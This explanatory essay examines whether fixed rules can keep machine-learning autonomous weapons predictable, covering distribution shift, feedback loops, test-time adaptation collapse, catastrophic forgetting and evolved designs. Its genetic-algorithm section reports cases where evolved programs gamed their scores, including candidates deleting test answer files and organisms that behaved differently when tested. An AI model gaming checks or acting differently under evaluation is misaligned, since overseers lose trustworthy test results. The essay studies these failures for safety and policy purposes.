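# Fixed Rules and Machine Learning in Autonomous Weapons: Can Constraints Keep a Learning System Predictable?

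## What do fixed rules, learning and self-evolution mean in a weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and engage (use force against) a target without a human carrying out those steps. People still build the weapon, switch it on and usually limit where and for how long it runs, but a sensor reading triggers the attack. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In September 2026, 128 states reached consensus on a text about them, The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

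Engineers wrote the control software of most existing autonomous weapons by hand, and it stays the same until someone edits it. Developers can now train parts of such software on data instead. This matters because armed forces test a weapon before they use it, and the results remain a useful guide only if the weapon keeps behaving much as it did in the test. One proposed way to keep the weapon predictable is to constrain the learned software with rules it cannot alter.

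### Which weapons count

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, currently defines an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when sensor data match a "target profile" (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). A target profile is a general description, such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. The definition covers mines, rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles, systems that protect tanks from incoming projectiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle an area until a target appears. It excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked.

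According to a United Nations transcript, delegates at the September 2026 session heard that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person chooses the class of targets but the weapon itself determines which objects in that class to attack.

Some writers want a narrower definition, under which an autonomous weapon must be able to learn or rewrite its own program. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue against this. Militaries could almost certainly not test a system that alters its own program in real time well enough to field it lawfully, so a definition that required this ability would rule out every autonomous weapon before any debate. They would add learning as an optional feature when describing a particular weapon. That seems right, and it is also practical because it keeps the ship's gun and the learning drone in one category, where people can compare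 them.

### Five functions, and who wrote each one

Lundgren and Wood also argue that autonomy belongs to individual functions, not whole machines. They use a military sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) to show that software which tracks a target after a human has identified it raises far fewer concerns than software which finds the target itself. Learning also varies by function. Engineers can build each function with a fixed rule or a learned component, and few weapons rely on learned components throughout. A fixed rule is an instruction or limit, written by people, that the system cannot change while it operates. A learned component is a part of the software whose behaviour came from training on data or from trial and error.

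| Function | What happens | Older defensive gun or missile | Weapon with a trained image recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A radar or camera turns the surroundings into numbers | Hardware and hand-written signal processing | Much the same, sometimes with learned filtering |
| Recognising | Software assigns the numbers to a type of object | Written limits on speed and path | Learned component |
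| Choosing | Software picks one candidate among several | Written order of priority | Usually written rules, applied to learned labels |
| Moving | Software aims the gun or steers the vehicle | Written control equations | Usually written; learned control is possible |
| Engaging | The weapon fires or detonates | Written firing conditions | Usually written conditions, one of them a score from the recogniser |

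The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes the same division of labour in civilian robots such as self-driving cars, where engineers generally used written rules for decisions and control and machine learning for vision. This division is only a convention, and developers can also train the moving and choosing functions, for instance by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which actions that earn more reward become more likely.

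The biggest difference between older and newer systems is in the recognising row. In an older air-defence system, sensors detect an incoming object, and the software fires if the object's speed and path are within set limits. An engineer with the source code can work out how the system will respond to any speed and path without firing a shot. This does not make the system safe, and the ICRC recalls that air-defence weapons have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could stop them. But when a hand-written condition caused the error, someone can find and change it.

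An image recogniser has no such line for "tank". UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains how developers build a recogniser. They train a neural network, a web of simple connected units, on a very large number of labelled pictures. ImageNet, a standard public collection, holds more than 14 million pictures in some 20,000 categories. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network tends to produce the right labels. The network can then label a picture it has never processed, typically with a score but without an explanation.

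Suppose engineers add a fixed rule to fire only if the score for "tank" exceeds 95%. Anyone can read that threshold, but which objects meet it depends entirely on the recogniser. The ICRC gives the example of a car whose software reports "89% stop sign", and asks how such a figure bears on predictability and whether 99.9% would be enough. If the recogniser changes, the same rule will allow the weapon to fire at different objects.

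*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that treaties and deployment norms do not distinguish conventional autonomous weapons from those built on modern AI, even though weapons built on modern AI may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions.

### Four ways the behaviour can change

A learned component turns an input *x* into an output *y* = *f*(*x*; θ). Training sets θ, the parameters (often millions of numbers) that determine which output a given input produces. A weapon's behaviour can change over its life in four ways, which differ in what happens to θ and in whether anybody approves the change.

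Developers can train the component, test it and then stop training it. The result is a frozen model, a learned component whose parameters θ no longer change once people have approved it. The ICRC found in 2019 that most civilian applications separated training from use in this way, because combining the two leads to more errors and failures. The inputs *x* to a frozen model still vary, however, so new camouflage, unusual weather or an unfamiliar type of truck can produce outputs that the testers never saw.

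Someone will eventually want to train the recogniser on that truck. One way is a gated update, a change to a learned component that people test and approve before they install it. The new parameters replace the old ones on a known date, and each version has its own test record. The weapon learns through these updates but runs a frozen model between them.

In situ learning, which engineers often call online learning, continues after a weapon has entered service, without a human approving each change. In symbols, θ at the next step is *U*(θ, *x*), where *U* is an update procedure written by people. *U* may itself be a fixed rule, but the parameters it produces depend on what the weapon encounters, so from the first real update onwards the weapon may be running a version that nobody has tested. The ICRC gives the cautionary example of a chatbot that kept learning after its release and was soon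 expressing extremist views.

Behaviour can also change while θ stays fixed, because the software stores information and uses it later. Now *y* = *f*(*x*, *m*; θ), where *m* is a memory or context that changes with use. Old weapons do this in a small way. A gun that follows a missile, for example, has to record where the missile was a moment ago. A modern software agent built on a language model can do far more, such as writing notes during one task and reading them during the next. The agent might then respond differently to the same scene, even though an inspector would find its parameter files unchanged.

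"Self-evolving" is a loose term that covers only some of these, most clearly in situ learning. Researchers who build software agents also apply it to systems that improve through stored notes, revised instructions or new tools while the underlying model stays frozen. It does not cover a frozen model with no lasting memory, and it normally excludes gated updates because people decide whether they happen. Genetic algorithms breed new designs from the best of many candidates, which is evolution in a more literal sense, but developers usually run them before a weapon exists and can freeze the winning design.

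The wording of a law therefore matters. A ban on changing parameters would not cover the agent with the notebook. The ICRC expresses concern about machine learning that allows a weapon's "functioning to change after being activated", which is broad enough to include changes through memory.

The word "parameters" is also ambiguous, because diplomats and soldiers use "mission parameters" to mean the limits that people set for one use of a weapon, such as target types, area, duration and number of attacks. A draft from the Geneva talks, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have required states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A weapon could stay within its area and time limits while the model's parameters, θ, changed every minute.

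### Three things "predictable" can mean

A manufacturer, a tester and a commander may mean different things when they call a weapon predictable. They may mean that it is repeatable, so the same input gives the same output. They may mean that it is reliable, with a known failure rate. Or they may mean that its effects are foreseeable, so a commander can tell in advance what a particular use will do.

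Repeatability is the easiest to get. Written rules normally have it, and so does a frozen recogniser if its designers add no randomness, since it gives the same image file the same score every time. Generative models, which produce text or images, often lack it because they pick among possible outputs partly at random. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI*, warns that they can bring uncontrolled non-determinism into weapons and judges them highly unsuitable for that use. But repeatability is of limited value in the field, where a camera almost never delivers exactly the same image twice. A network can also be repeatable even when its own developers cannot explain how it gets from picture to label. Predictability in the ICRC's "narrow" sense requires more than repeatability, because it means knowing the process by which a system carries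 out its task.

Testers measure reliability by counting failures. If a weapon passes 3,000 independent trials without one, standard statistics support the claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than about once in a thousand uses. The claim applies only to the version tested, in conditions like those of the trials. The ICRC notes that testers cannot try every input or even know what share of the possible outputs they have covered. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, adds that autonomous systems will not always perform in real use as they did in testing, and that some of their failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. In situ learning adds to the problem because it changes θ after the failure rate has been measured.

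International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, depends most on foreseeability. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The ICRC reads this to mean that before activating an autonomous weapon, a commander must judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.

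A fully deterministic device can fail to meet this demand. An anti-personnel mine may detonate every time something above a set weight presses on it, which makes it repeatable and reliable. Yet the person who lays it cannot know whether a soldier or a child will step on it, or in which year. The ICRC uses the mine to make this point, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines.

So removing the learning from a weapon is not enough to make its effects foreseeable. That also depends heavily on limits on its use. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends restricting the type of target, the duration and the area, keeping civilians away, and letting a person supervise and intervene. It sets the legal standard at "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an attack. A recogniser with some odd blind spots, active for ten minutes over empty sea,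 may surprise a commander less than a simple mine that stays live for twenty years. For a future treaty, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends a draft ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, alongside a separate requirement that the weapons themselves function predictably and reliably.

Fixed rules look most promising where they don't depend on anything learned. A timer outside the learned software can shut the weapon off after an hour however much the recogniser has changed, provided the timer and the switch work. Engineers apply the same idea to movement with a safety layer, a fixed component that checks a learned controller's commands and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The rule "attack only military vehicles" does depend on learning, because the recogniser determines in practice what counts as a military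 vehicle. This raises the question of what anyone can still promise about the behaviour of the whole system if the learned part may change and the rules may not.

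## How can learning make a predictable system unpredictable?

Test results hold only for the version tested, in conditions like those of the trials, but a learning weapon can change after testing and operate in different conditions. Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist, raised this concern with governments at the UN weapons talks ten years ago. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), he argued that each new task or strategy a system learns can alter its behaviour, and that nobody can retest a system that never stops learning. Researchers have since measured several ways learning goes wrong, mostly in image recognisers and language models and rarely in weapons.

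### Surroundings that differ from the training data

The simplest cause is distribution shift, which means that the weapon encounters a different mix of inputs in service from the one in its training and tests. This can change the error rate of even a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed in service, because that rate is an average over the conditions the model encounters. Suppose a frozen recogniser misclassifies 2% of clear images and 40% of foggy ones. Its overall error rate would be 3.9% in a test where 5% of images are foggy and 21% in a winter where 50% are.

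In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that performed badly when its images came from a different sensor. It had worked with images from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. The new sensor looked for several missiles from almost directly above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was then right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence scores were 90%. Simpson found the false confidence more worrying than the errors and blamed it on the training data.

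In war, an opponent can cause the shift on purpose. Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* (June 2026) that Russian forces had painted military vehicles in bold patterns that could hide them from Ukrainian drones. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", so they no longer resemble the pictures on which developers trained the classifier. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The cycle he describes is plausible, though the evidence for it here is his expert explanation, not a count of missed trucks.

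The change can also happen without anyone intending it. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) notes that the surroundings drift further from the training data the longer a conflict lasts, and that even a new uniform can cause errors in a system that recognises combatants. Developers can respond to each change with a gated update, but collecting thousands of labelled pictures takes time, which makes it tempting to let the weapon adjust itself in the field.

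### A detector that recalibrates itself

A detector could give every object a threat score and flag the top 10%. A designer might prefer this to a fixed cut-off because the threshold moves with the scores, so the detector keeps working when dust or an ageing sensor lowers them all. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 objects are real threats. The detector flags 100 objects, and if it ranks them well, they are the right ones.

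Later most of the threats leave, and only 10 remain among 1,000 objects, but the detector still flags 100. At least 90 of those are harmless, so at most 10% of the flags are correct, whereas before all of them could have been. In general, if the detector flags a share *q* of *N* objects and there are *T* real threats, at least *qN* − *T* of the flags are false. If there were instead 300 threats among the 1,000 objects, the same detector would miss at least 200.

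The detector followed the fixed rule "flag the top 10%" throughout, and nobody edited its code. The cut-off moved because the detector recalculates it from the objects it meets, which makes the cut-off a very simple learned parameter. An inspector could read and understand the whole program in a minute, but could not predict how many harmless objects it would flag next month without knowing how many threats there would be.

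The detector also cannot detect its own mistake. Its cut-off falls both when dust dims the sensor and when the threats withdraw, but recalibrating is the right response only to dust. A designer could add a minimum score below which the detector flags nothing. That would prevent many of the false alarms, but it would bring back the problem with dust. Somebody has to check a sample of the objects and feed the correct answers back to the detector to tell the two situations apart.

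### Systems that shape their own training data

Unlike the detector, which does not affect its surroundings, other systems change the data they later learn from. Engineers call this a feedback loop. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical example. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. Doctors do not offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted chance below 10%, so this patient and others like them go without it and die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

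The 10% limit stayed fixed for the whole period. By acting on it, the hospital produced the deaths that seemed to justify it.

A model's success can also mislead it when it is retrained. In another of their examples, software warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, doctors step in, and the collapse never comes, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. If developers retrained the model on such records without allowing for the treatment, they could teach it to stop warning about the kind of patients it had helped to save.

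A weapon that learned from the results of its own strikes would have a similar blind spot. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a civilian case in which a lender's later data cover only the loans its model led it to approve. The weapon would get some evidence about the objects it attacked but very little about those it didn't, so it could keep missing the same kind of target without any sign of error. Even after a strike, there may be nobody nearby to report what the object was.

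Predictive policing is the best-studied parallel. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recounts earlier findings that such software can send police back to the same neighbourhoods repeatedly, regardless of the actual crime rate, but it also finds that some feedback loops reduce bias. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three prediction systems on real crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew in most scenarios, but it could shrink when the pattern of reported crime moved to other areas. A developer who knows that a feedback loop exists may therefore still not know whether it will increase or reduce bias.

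Human approval of each update does not remove the problem, because a system's outputs can still affect the data used to train its next version. Scotland's health service, for example, scores patients' risk of emergency admission. As *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* points out, family doctors can already see the scores from one version and may act on them, which could affect the data used to train the next.

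A loop can also run entirely inside the software. In test-time adaptation, a recogniser keeps adjusting its parameters in use without anyone telling it the right answers. It usually treats its own predictions as roughly correct and learns from them. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, studied a common version with two copies of one network. One copy, the "student", learns from the outputs of the other, the "teacher". The teacher then moves a little towards the student:

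new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

With the usual setting of β = 0.999, the teacher changes slowly, but after *n* updates the original, tested network has a direct weight of only β to the power *n* in it. That weight is about 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. The student's mistakes also enter the teacher and make its answers worse, and the student then learns from those answers. Many engineers took the teacher's slow change to be a safeguard.

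Sójka and colleagues tested this on photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. They compared the moving teacher with a fixed one (β = 1), using two training methods. The "consistency" method trains the student to match the teacher's answers on altered copies of a picture. The "contrastive" method trains it to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of the same picture and distinct descriptions to different pictures. The figures are the student's average accuracy in percent.

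| Set-up | One pass through the pictures | Twenty passes | A separate test with slowly changing damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency, moving teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency, fixed teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive, moving teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive, fixed teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

Over one pass, every learning version did better than the frozen model, so a tester who stopped there would have approved them all. Over twenty passes, the consistency method with a moving teacher did less than half as well as the frozen model. Longer tests help, but it is hard to say how long is enough. In another experiment, an even slower-moving teacher (β = 0.9999) did better than the fixed teacher over 20 repetitions but far worse over 100.

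Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, describe how errors in this kind of decline build up until the network puts almost every picture into a few classes. Their remedy is to measure how concentrated the predictions are and reset part of the network when that measure rises above its long-run average. In their tests, the measure tracked accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.88. But it has the same weakness as the recalibrating detector. It uses no true answers, so a road that really did fill up with one type of truck could look like a network in decline.

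### New learning that erases old skills

Feedback damages what a network is learning now, but training can also damage what it learned earlier, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network uses the same parameters for many tasks. Ideally, each update would reduce the total error across every task so far, but if the data for old tasks is gone, only the error on the current task can be measured. Training then changes whatever parameters reduce that error, including those an older skill relied on.

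Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured this in radar signal recognition, which has a clear military use. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the hub that supported the work. The team took 54 signal types from four public collections of synthetic signals and split them into ten tasks for a network to learn in turn. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the network's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

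A network trained on all the data together, in a single pass, scored 68.1%. One that learned the tasks in sequence, with no protection against forgetting, finished at 21.2%. Its score on each task fell by an average of 47 points from just after it learned the task to the end of the run. Making five passes through each task's data instead of one raised the final score to 25.3%, but increased the average loss on old tasks to 61 points.

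The team then tested 18 protective methods. GEM, the best method when used alone, reached 62.8% after a single pass. It stores examples from earlier tasks and alters any update that would increase the error on one of those tasks. This fixed constraint on learning itself worked fairly well. A variant that needs less computation checks the average over the old tasks instead of each one separately. It reached only 34.6%, the worst result of the 18, so a small reduction in computation removed most of the constraint's benefit.

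Another method, PackNet, locks a set of parameters after each task so that later training cannot change them. It forgot essentially nothing, but it had fewer free parameters for each new task and finished at only 51.4%. Rabie and colleagues reached 66.2% by combining parts of several methods, close to the result for the network trained on everything at once.

All these scores come from a setting in which the network receives each signal with a label showing which of the ten tasks it belongs to. A weapon in the field would often not have that label. Without it, simply mixing stored examples into the training closed 46–55% of the gap between the unprotected network and the one trained on everything, compared with 77–88% when the label was available.

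Forgetting on this scale also occurs with data other than radar signals. *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in software that recognises targets in radar images. In language models, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that training on medical questions cut one model's performance in mathematics by 32.5 points. Choosing the training examples carefully reduced the loss to 2.5 points.

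*LiT* (2026), which trained language models on eight tasks in a row, may contain the most awkward result for testers. A standard fine-tuning method at first did better on one early task than the paper's own method, which is designed to preserve old skills. After all eight tasks, the standard method scored 16.3 on that early task and the paper's method scored 57.9. Scores under the standard method also fell sharply and then partly recovered during training, so a test's result would have depended on when someone ran it.

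It would help if developers could predict when forgetting will be severe. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis written in 2023, Graham (2026) looked for a link between how much a simple learner forgot and how similar the old and new tasks were. Forgetting varied widely across a hundred trials, and similarity had no statistically significant effect of its own. The learner was a small table of values rather than a neural network, so this is weak evidence about weapons, but it does not support the hope that small changes of task are safe.

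The skill may not be permanently lost. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) argues that accuracy scores don't distinguish knowledge a network has lost from knowledge it still holds but cannot access. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to repair the network, but in the field the weapon fails either way, and its operators may not find out until it encounters an old type of target again.

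### Exploration, tampering and other learners

A system that learns by reinforcement has to try actions with unknown results, or it may never find better ones. In the simplest scheme, which Graham describes, the system picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one it currently rates best. If ε is 1% and there are ten possible actions, the system takes the best-rated one 99.1% of the time and each of the others 0.1% of the time. Over 100 decisions, the chance of at least one random pick is about 63%.

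Random exploration is harmless in a simulator. In a live weapon, it would mean that the system occasionally took an action its software did not rate best, at a moment nobody could predict. There appears to be no public record of a fielded weapon causing harm in this way, and the risk is one of the easier ones to remove, because developers can set the exploration rate, ε, to zero before the weapon enters service. The system may still learn from experience, but more slowly and with fewer chances to correct a mistaken estimate.

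An opponent can also corrupt the data a system learns from, which is called data poisoning. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) studied image classifiers that learn new classes in stages. Tampering with the data at one stage can disrupt learning at the next, and may also make the classifier forget what it learned before. A check made right after the tampering could therefore miss some of the damage.

The extremist chatbot that the ICRC cites is a simple civilian example of bad input after release. Frozen models are also vulnerable, since someone may have tampered with the original training data, but people can inspect that data before they approve the weapon. If a weapon learns in situ, an opponent can influence its training data for as long as it is in use.

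Weapons are also harder to predict when they work together. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists cooperating "swarms" among the developments that make it harder for users to know where and when an attack will happen and what might trigger it. This is true even if the weapons in the swarm are no longer learning. If they are, each adapts to the behaviour of the others, and a test of one weapon is a poor guide to how it will act once its partners have changed. Ten weapons, each in one of three possible versions, can form 59,049 combinations.

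Wallach warned that complex adaptive systems can have tipping points, at which they reorganise suddenly. There is no well-documented case of this among learning weapons. The closest measured analogue may be Sójka and colleagues' experiment with two copies of a network that learned from each other. Both declined together, and holding one fixed prevented the collapse. But the experiment tested a single program on a laboratory benchmark, which is too little evidence to assume that stopping one drone from learning would stabilise a swarm.

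### What learning can repair

The same experiments also suggest that learning in service can help. In the table above, the frozen model identified fewer than one in five damaged photographs. With a fixed teacher, the adapting networks did better in every column, and the contrastive version roughly doubled the frozen model's score. A weapon that never learns keeps making the same mistakes in dust, fog or unfamiliar paint until someone installs an update.

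Not every adapting system declines. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three adaptation methods, without resetting them, over 256 batches of pictures with six kinds of damage. None showed a sustained fall in accuracy. One scored 74.4% on noisy pictures at first and 76.4% when the same noise returned 160 batches later. This is counter-evidence, but the run was short, and Sójka and colleagues found that the decline tends to show up only on longer runs.

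Doctors face the same choice between freezing a model and updating it. Balcarcel and colleagues accept that a model that never changes cannot keep improving patients' outcomes as patients and treatments change. They recommend constant monitoring and revision, but warn that frequent updates can introduce new biases unless people evaluate the updates carefully.

So learning can make a system more reliable on average without making its behaviour easier to foresee. A fixed teacher limits how far the student strays, but the student still changes with every batch, which produces new untested versions. An average also doesn't show which pictures the network now gets wrong. A commander may be better off with a recogniser that is known to fail in fog than with one that fails less often but in conditions nobody can predict, at least if the commander can wait for the fog to lift.

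### How much of the risk comes from learning?

We can divide the risk by asking which failures would still happen if the system stopped learning. The Air Force recogniser would still have failed on the new camera angle, and the striped trucks would still confuse a frozen classifier, because those failures come from novel inputs.

New situations are more dangerous when a system is opaque, because its users cannot tell which changes matter. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that users of an opaque autonomous weapon may not know what mistakes it could make, or why. Without that knowledge, they cannot limit its use to avoid those mistakes. This problem also applies to a frozen model.

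The recalibrating detector is the opposite case. Nothing about it is opaque, but it would still surprise an operator who had seen it work well the month before, because its learning process had since lowered the cut-off to meet a quota. This would not have happened if the cut-off had been frozen.

Learning makes a system's output depend on all its inputs so far, and often on their order, so two weapons from the same production line can behave differently after a week in different places. To foresee what one of them will do, a commander would need to know its past as well as its surroundings. This dependence on history creates the risks of forgetting, exploration, tampering in service and feedback loops, though feedback loops can also work through gated updates. Stopping the learning stops all of these but leaves the weapon more exposed to novel situations.

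Learning can also make a system more opaque. Wood and Rebera note that if a system can rewrite its program while it operates, people may be unable to establish afterwards which code was running. Saving a copy of every version would partly solve this problem for investigators, but it would not help the person who has to judge, before the attack, what the next version will do.

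## What happens when systems are left to evolve?

The training methods described so far adjust a single system a little at a time. A genetic algorithm works on many candidate designs at once and breeds new ones from the best. Engineers have used genetic algorithms to design circuits, repair software and produce tactics for simulated fighter aircraft, and researchers now apply similar ideas to software agents that rewrite their own code. These methods often work well, and often produce results their users did not expect. How much that matters for a weapon depends largely on whether the search ends before people approve the design.

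### How a genetic algorithm works

Suppose a designer wants a small drone to cross a simulated forest without hitting any trees. Each candidate design is a string of four digits, and each digit switches one behaviour on (1) or off (0). In order, the behaviours are climbing over obstacles, slowing down among trees, turning away from the nearest trunk, and waiting on the ground until the way ahead is clear.

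With all four behaviours switched off, the drone hits six trees. Each of the first three behaviours prevents one collision. The fourth prevents all six by keeping the drone from taking off, because the way ahead is never clear in this forest.

The designer also has to choose a fitness score, a number that ranks the candidates. The designer picks ten minus the number of collisions, so the design 0000 scores 4 and 1110, the one the designer hopes for, scores 7.

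The algorithm starts with a population, here four random designs, and runs each one in the simulator to get its score. Selection keeps the two best as parents. Recombination cuts both parents after the second digit and joins the first half of each to the second half of the other to make two children. Mutation flips one random digit in one of the children. The two parents and two children form the next generation, and the steps repeat.

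| Stage | Designs, with scores | Average | Where the new designs came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1100 (6), 0010 (5), 0000 (4), 0000 (4) | 4.75 | Chance |
| Generation 1 | 1100 (6), 0010 (5), 1110 (7), 0100 (5) | 5.75 | 1100 and 0010 produced 1110 and 0000; mutation turned 0000 into 0100 |
| Generation 2 | 1110 (7), 1100 (6), 1110 (7), 1101 (10) | 7.5 | 1110 and 1100 produced 1110 and 1100; mutation turned 1100 into 1101 |

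After the first generation, the search has combined two partial solutions into exactly what the designer wanted. After the second, a chance mutation has produced a drone that sits on the ground and gets a perfect score. That drone will be a parent in the next round, and its fourth digit will soon spread through the population.

The selection process worked correctly, but it used only the score, and the score counted only collisions, while the designer wanted a drone that flies without them. Eight of the sixteen possible designs have the fourth digit switched on, and all of them score 10 without flying. Only one design that flies scores as high as 7. When unwanted solutions are this common, a better search algorithm just finds them sooner. The designer could give a score of zero to any drone that fails to cross the forest, but would first have to watch a top-scoring drone and notice that it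 never moved.

### High scores that nobody wanted

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects real cases of this from the researchers who ran the experiments. In one case from 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design the control software for a system that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. When an aircraft hooks a cable, the software varies the pressure on two drums to slow it smoothly. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

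The fault was in the simulator. When a force was too large for the computer's memory to store, the number rolled over to zero. The evolved software applied a force this large, so the simulator recorded no force and scored the landing as gentle.

In another case, engineers used a program called GenProg to evolve repairs for faulty software. They limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and the search produced programs that slept forever. These fully satisfied the fixed rule, because sleeping uses no processor time. In a separate experiment, the engineers scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and because of how the engineers had written the test, it and all the others then got perfect scores.

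The case most relevant to weapons testing comes from Charles Ofria, who studied small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, tested the mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The isolated environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but copied faster everywhere else.

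Ofria then randomised the test inputs. This helped, but programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, and one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Repeating the test might not have solved this. A program that performs the tasks half the time passes ten tests in a row less than once in a thousand attempts, but one that performs them 5% of the time passes all ten about 60% of the time. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each family line during normal running and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

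The test removed the variants that looked fast during testing, so the fast variants that remained were the ones that looked slow there, though none of these programs planned to deceive anyone. The same could happen to a weapon if its developers repeatedly bred new designs from the ones that passed an approval test. The test would then be part of the fitness score, and the developers would need a different test that they had never used in the search.

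Lehman and colleagues chose their "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions, so the cases show that such failures happen but not how often. They think a gap between the intended goal and the actual score is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. The researchers usually found the flaw and could fix it, which is encouraging, but the collection can only include flaws that somebody found.

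### A circuit that its own diagram could not explain

In all of those cases, a person who looked closely at the result could see what was wrong. The design in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) was much harder to understand. Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to configure a square of 100 cells on a chip that software can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits fully described each candidate circuit. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

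This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random strings and tested each one on the real chip instead of in a simulator. Each circuit received ten half-second tones in random order, and its score depended on how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. The last unwanted spikes in the output disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the search at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

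Thompson then worked out which cells mattered by fixing them at constant values and checking whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no wired path through which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of them badly damaged performance. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

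The circuit was also closely fitted to the conditions in which it had evolved. During the search, the temperature had varied over a ten-degree range centred on about 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Its output became unsteady at 43°C, with a light bulb next to the chip, and at 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open. When Thompson loaded the best string into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population was almost perfect there, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. Thompson did not try a second chip in this experiment but worried that the circuit would fail on one. As a remedy, he proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and voltages.

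The circuit's design was frozen by the end, and anyone could read all 1,800 bits of it. But an engineer who relied on the wiring diagram would have been wrong about which cells the circuit needed. So freezing an evolved design and handing it to an inspector is not enough unless the inspector can understand it.

Thompson also explains why human designs are usually readable. Engineers break a system into parts they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at each level. He removed these constraints so that the search could use everything the silicon could do. Designers who want a readable evolved design can restore the constraints before the search starts, as the military projects did by evolving rules.

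### Evolved rules for simulated air combat

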